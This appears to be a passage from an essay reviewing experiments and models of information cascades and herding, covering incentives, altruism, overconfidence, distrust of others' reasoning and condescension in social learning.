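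In *Information Cascades*, Hung and Plott (2001) varied the incentives. Some subjects earned money for their own correct guesses, as in Anderson and Holt's experiment, and cascades formed again. Others earned money if the majority of guesses was right, and cascades were much rarer. A third group earned more for agreeing with the majority than for being right, and many cascades formed.

When people are paid according to whether the majority is right, one person's mistake does her no harm unless it changes the majority. She also has a reason to let others know what she drew. If ten people each draw from the urn and all announce their draws, the majority is correct about 86 per cent of the time, counting a tie as half. If they fall into the usual cascades instead, it is correct just under 80 per cent of the time.

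Ali and Kartik showed that the usual herd can also be an equilibrium when everyone wants the majority to be right, but Hung and Plott's subjects mostly avoided it. A shared goal can therefore help people coordinate on revealing their evidence, at least in a small group. The experiment does not show that people would sacrifice their own accuracy to do so, because paying them when the majority is right removes most of that sacrifice.

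Stronger rewards for individual accuracy may make people more likely to copy others. *Financial Incentives And Herding* describes two online experiments in which people answered trivia questions and then saw the most popular answer. They were more likely to switch to it if they earned money for being correct. Switching may well have been sensible, since a popular answer is often right. But a planner who wants people to reveal what they know shouldn't expect a larger prize for correct choices to help.

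### Telling the explanations apart

People who rely on their own draws for longer than they should may be trying to help their successors. They may also overrate their own evidence, make errors, or doubt that earlier guessers reasoned sensibly. All of these can produce the same guess in an ordinary queue, so to tell these causes apart, experimenters have to change something that affects only one of them.

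| Explanation | Change in the experiment | Expected effect on reliance on one's own draw |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for successors | hide a person's guess from everyone else | falls |
| Overrating one's own evidence | show everyone's draws openly | persists |
| Distrust of others' reasoning | replace predecessors with computers that follow a known rule | falls |
| Errors | make errors more expensive | errors become rarer in both directions |

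March and Ziegelmeyer made the first change in their study of altruism. Each session had seven "observed" subjects, whose guesses became public, and eight "unobserved" subjects, whose guesses stayed private. Both groups saw the same public guesses and had draws of the same accuracy, so they faced the same problem. A correct guess earned one euro.

Observed subjects relied more on their own draws than unobserved ones when the reward for following others was moderately weak. When that reward was strong, the two groups behaved alike. In a second experiment, subjects could see after each round which draws had led to the public guesses. The effect of being observed grew, presumably because subjects could see more clearly that public guesses carried useful evidence.

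A calculation with the urn shows why subjects are altruistic only when they give up little by it. Suppose the first two observed subjects say blue, the third draws yellow, and everyone expects her to announce her draw. If she says yellow, she loses a third of a correct guess on average, and the nine people who guess after her gain about 0.62 correct guesses between them. She would say yellow only if she valued a stranger's correct guess at more than half of her own. A subject who is nearly undecided would need to be much less generous.

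Being watched might have affected the subjects in some other way, such as by making them want to look independent. March and Ziegelmeyer report some evidence against this in the published version of the study. Observed guesses revealed less when fewer successors could benefit from them, even though the guesses were still public.

Even unobserved subjects relied slightly too much on their own draws when the reward for following others was weakest, so altruism isn't the whole explanation. Goeree and colleagues attribute such behaviour mainly to overrating one's own evidence. They estimate that subjects treat one draw as if it were about two and a half, so a draw that is right two times in three moves their odds by a factor of 5.5 instead of 2. Adding this bias to their model of errors improves its fit far more than adding mistaken beliefs about how often others err.

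The other two changes in the table point to a different cause. In *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory*, March and Ziegelmeyer (2018) first showed subjects other people's signals, then the guesses of computers programmed to reason correctly, and finally the guesses of real people. Subjects with weak or medium signals learned rather well from a few contrary guesses by computers, but they became too reluctant to follow real people's guesses because they wrongly believed that those people had paid little attention to their own signals.

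This is better evidence than how well a model fits, because the last two experiments differed only in the source of the guesses. Kübler and Weizsäcker had already suggested distrust as an explanation in 2004. When the guesses came from people, 49 per cent of subjects relied too much on their own signals, but 34 per cent followed others too readily.

### Crowds that persuade the well informed

Cascades are fragile in theory, so one person with better evidence should break them. Koessler, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues (2008) tested this in *Fragility of Information Cascades* by letting subjects with more accurate draws watch a queue of less informed ones. Draws were right two times in three for the queue and four times in five for the better-informed subjects, and the initial odds were 55 to 45. With these numbers, the better-informed subjects should always have followed their own draws.

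Better informed subjects broke slightly less than 35 per cent of the cascades that they should have broken. Less informed subjects followed a run of two identical guesses about two thirds of the time and almost always followed a run of more than four. When Koessler and colleagues paid subjects to state their beliefs accurately, the subjects' stated confidence in a run rose with its length, even after the point where a selfish cascade would have begun.

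A run of eight deserves somewhat more trust than a run of two, because real runs keep revealing a little evidence, as they did in Anderson and Holt's experiment. The important question is whether the longer run deserves enough trust to outweigh a strong signal.

March and Ziegelmeyer checked this in their 2018 study by estimating how much evidence the runs contained. A run was worth at most two medium signals, each of which moved the odds by a factor of 2. Starting from odds of 55 to 45, a run could therefore raise them to at most 4.9 to 1. The strongest private signals moved the odds by a factor of 6, so subjects who received one should always have followed it. Yet when guesses against their signal led by four or more, the average subject followed the majority. Subjects with strong signals would have earned more if they had seen nobody else's guesses.

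Distrust can't explain this, since it would make people follow less. The same mistake appeared when subjects saw other people's signals directly, and it was worse when they saw guesses by computers. March and Ziegelmeyer conclude that people weigh many similar pieces of evidence incorrectly and read too much into each guess. Doubts about other people's reasoning reduced these errors.

They also describe an experiment by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker in which subjects saw the choices of a whole group from the previous period. Those choices already reflected earlier ones, so subjects should sometimes have gone against them to avoid counting the same evidence twice, but they imitated too much. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite field experiments in which financial professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade made a similar mistake, following other people's wrong choices against their own signals.

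### When a bias helps the queue

Someone who overrates her own evidence makes more mistakes but reveals more to her successors. Bernardo and Welch (2001), in *On the Evolution of Overconfidence and Entrepreneurs*, used this to explain why overconfidence survives. The entrepreneurs in their model ignore the herd and act on their own information. They fail more often, but groups that include some of them make better choices. The best share of entrepreneurs depends on the group's size, the entrepreneurs' degree of overconfidence and the accuracy of people's information.

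In the urn experiment, students who always announced their own draws would help later students in the same way that isolated students do, but they would be wrong a third of the time. Bernardo and Welch find that the long-run share of entrepreneurs balances this harm to the individual against the benefit to the group.

People may also differ in how much they overrate their evidence. In March and Ziegelmeyer's *Behavioral Social Learning* (2009), each person gives her own signal a private weight, and the others know only how these weights vary across the population. A student who counts her draw as three draws follows it until the public odds pass 8 to 1. If the weights have no upper limit, someone may act on her signal however certain the crowd is, just as if signals were unbounded. Later agents must understand the mixture of weights to interpret these actions correctly. If they know only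 how often each action goes with each state, they can become extremely confident of the wrong state.

Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2023), in *The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning*, found exactly how much bias helps when signals are unbounded. Their agents interpret their own signals correctly but misjudge how often other people receive very strong ones, believing the tail exponent is *b* when it is really α. Condescending agents think such signals are rarer than they are, so their *b* is larger than α. Learning is efficient when *b* − α is strictly between 0 and 1. For any other nonzero difference, even almost sure learning fails.

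A rough calculation explains these limits. In an unbroken run, agents' doubt falls roughly as *n*^(−1/*b*), so a larger *b* keeps them doubtful for longer. The chance that the *n*-th agent dissents is then roughly *n*^(−α/*b*) if the run is wrong and *n*^(−(α + 1)/*b*) if it is right. Good learning requires these chances to have an infinite sum in a wrong run, so that it ends, and a finite sum in a right run, so that it can last. The table applies this to uniform private beliefs, for which α is 1.

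| Exponent that agents believe in | Chance of dissent from a wrong run | Chance of dissent from a right run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/*n*² | 1/*n*⁴ | a wrong herd may last forever |
| 1 (correct) | 1/*n* | 1/*n*² | mistakes end, but their expected number is infinite |
| 1.5 | 1/*n*^(2/3) | 1/*n*^(4/3) | efficient learning |
| 2 | 1/√*n* | 1/*n* | agents never settle on one action |

Mildly condescending agents thus dissent about as often as they would under the planner's subsidies in Brandl and colleagues' scheme, but without being paid. Each agent would still do better individually if she judged the others correctly.

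With bounded signals, condescension can make wrong herds rarer but cannot eliminate them. Suppose every student in the urn experiment thinks the others' draws are right 55 per cent of the time, when they are right two times in three. Copying then begins at a lead of four instead of two, and one herd in 17 is wrong. If the students put the figure at 60 per cent, copying still begins at a lead of two and wrong herds are as common as before.

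### What a short queue cannot show

The table shows that learning depends on how quickly dissent fades as a run grows. Experiments provide little evidence about this because their sequences are short. Two thirds of the observations in Weizsäcker's data come from sequences of at most six people, and Goeree and colleagues used sequences of at most forty. Under the best protocol for the urn, roughly the first 35 students announce their own draws, so a queue of forty ends soon after copying should begin.

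Suppose 10 per cent of the people with contrary draws still announce them at the fortieth place. The outcome then depends on how that share changes at later places, *n*. If it falls as 4/*n*, and later people interpret the guesses correctly, asymptotic learning occurs. If it stays at 10 per cent, about one late guess in thirty will always be wrong. If it falls as 160/*n*², only two or three more dissenters can be expected in a wrong herd, however long the queue, so the herd may survive.

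Subjects in these experiments also play many rounds and usually learn the right answer after each one, so they can find out how far to trust a crowd, while a patient deciding whether to accept a kidney doesn't get that practice.
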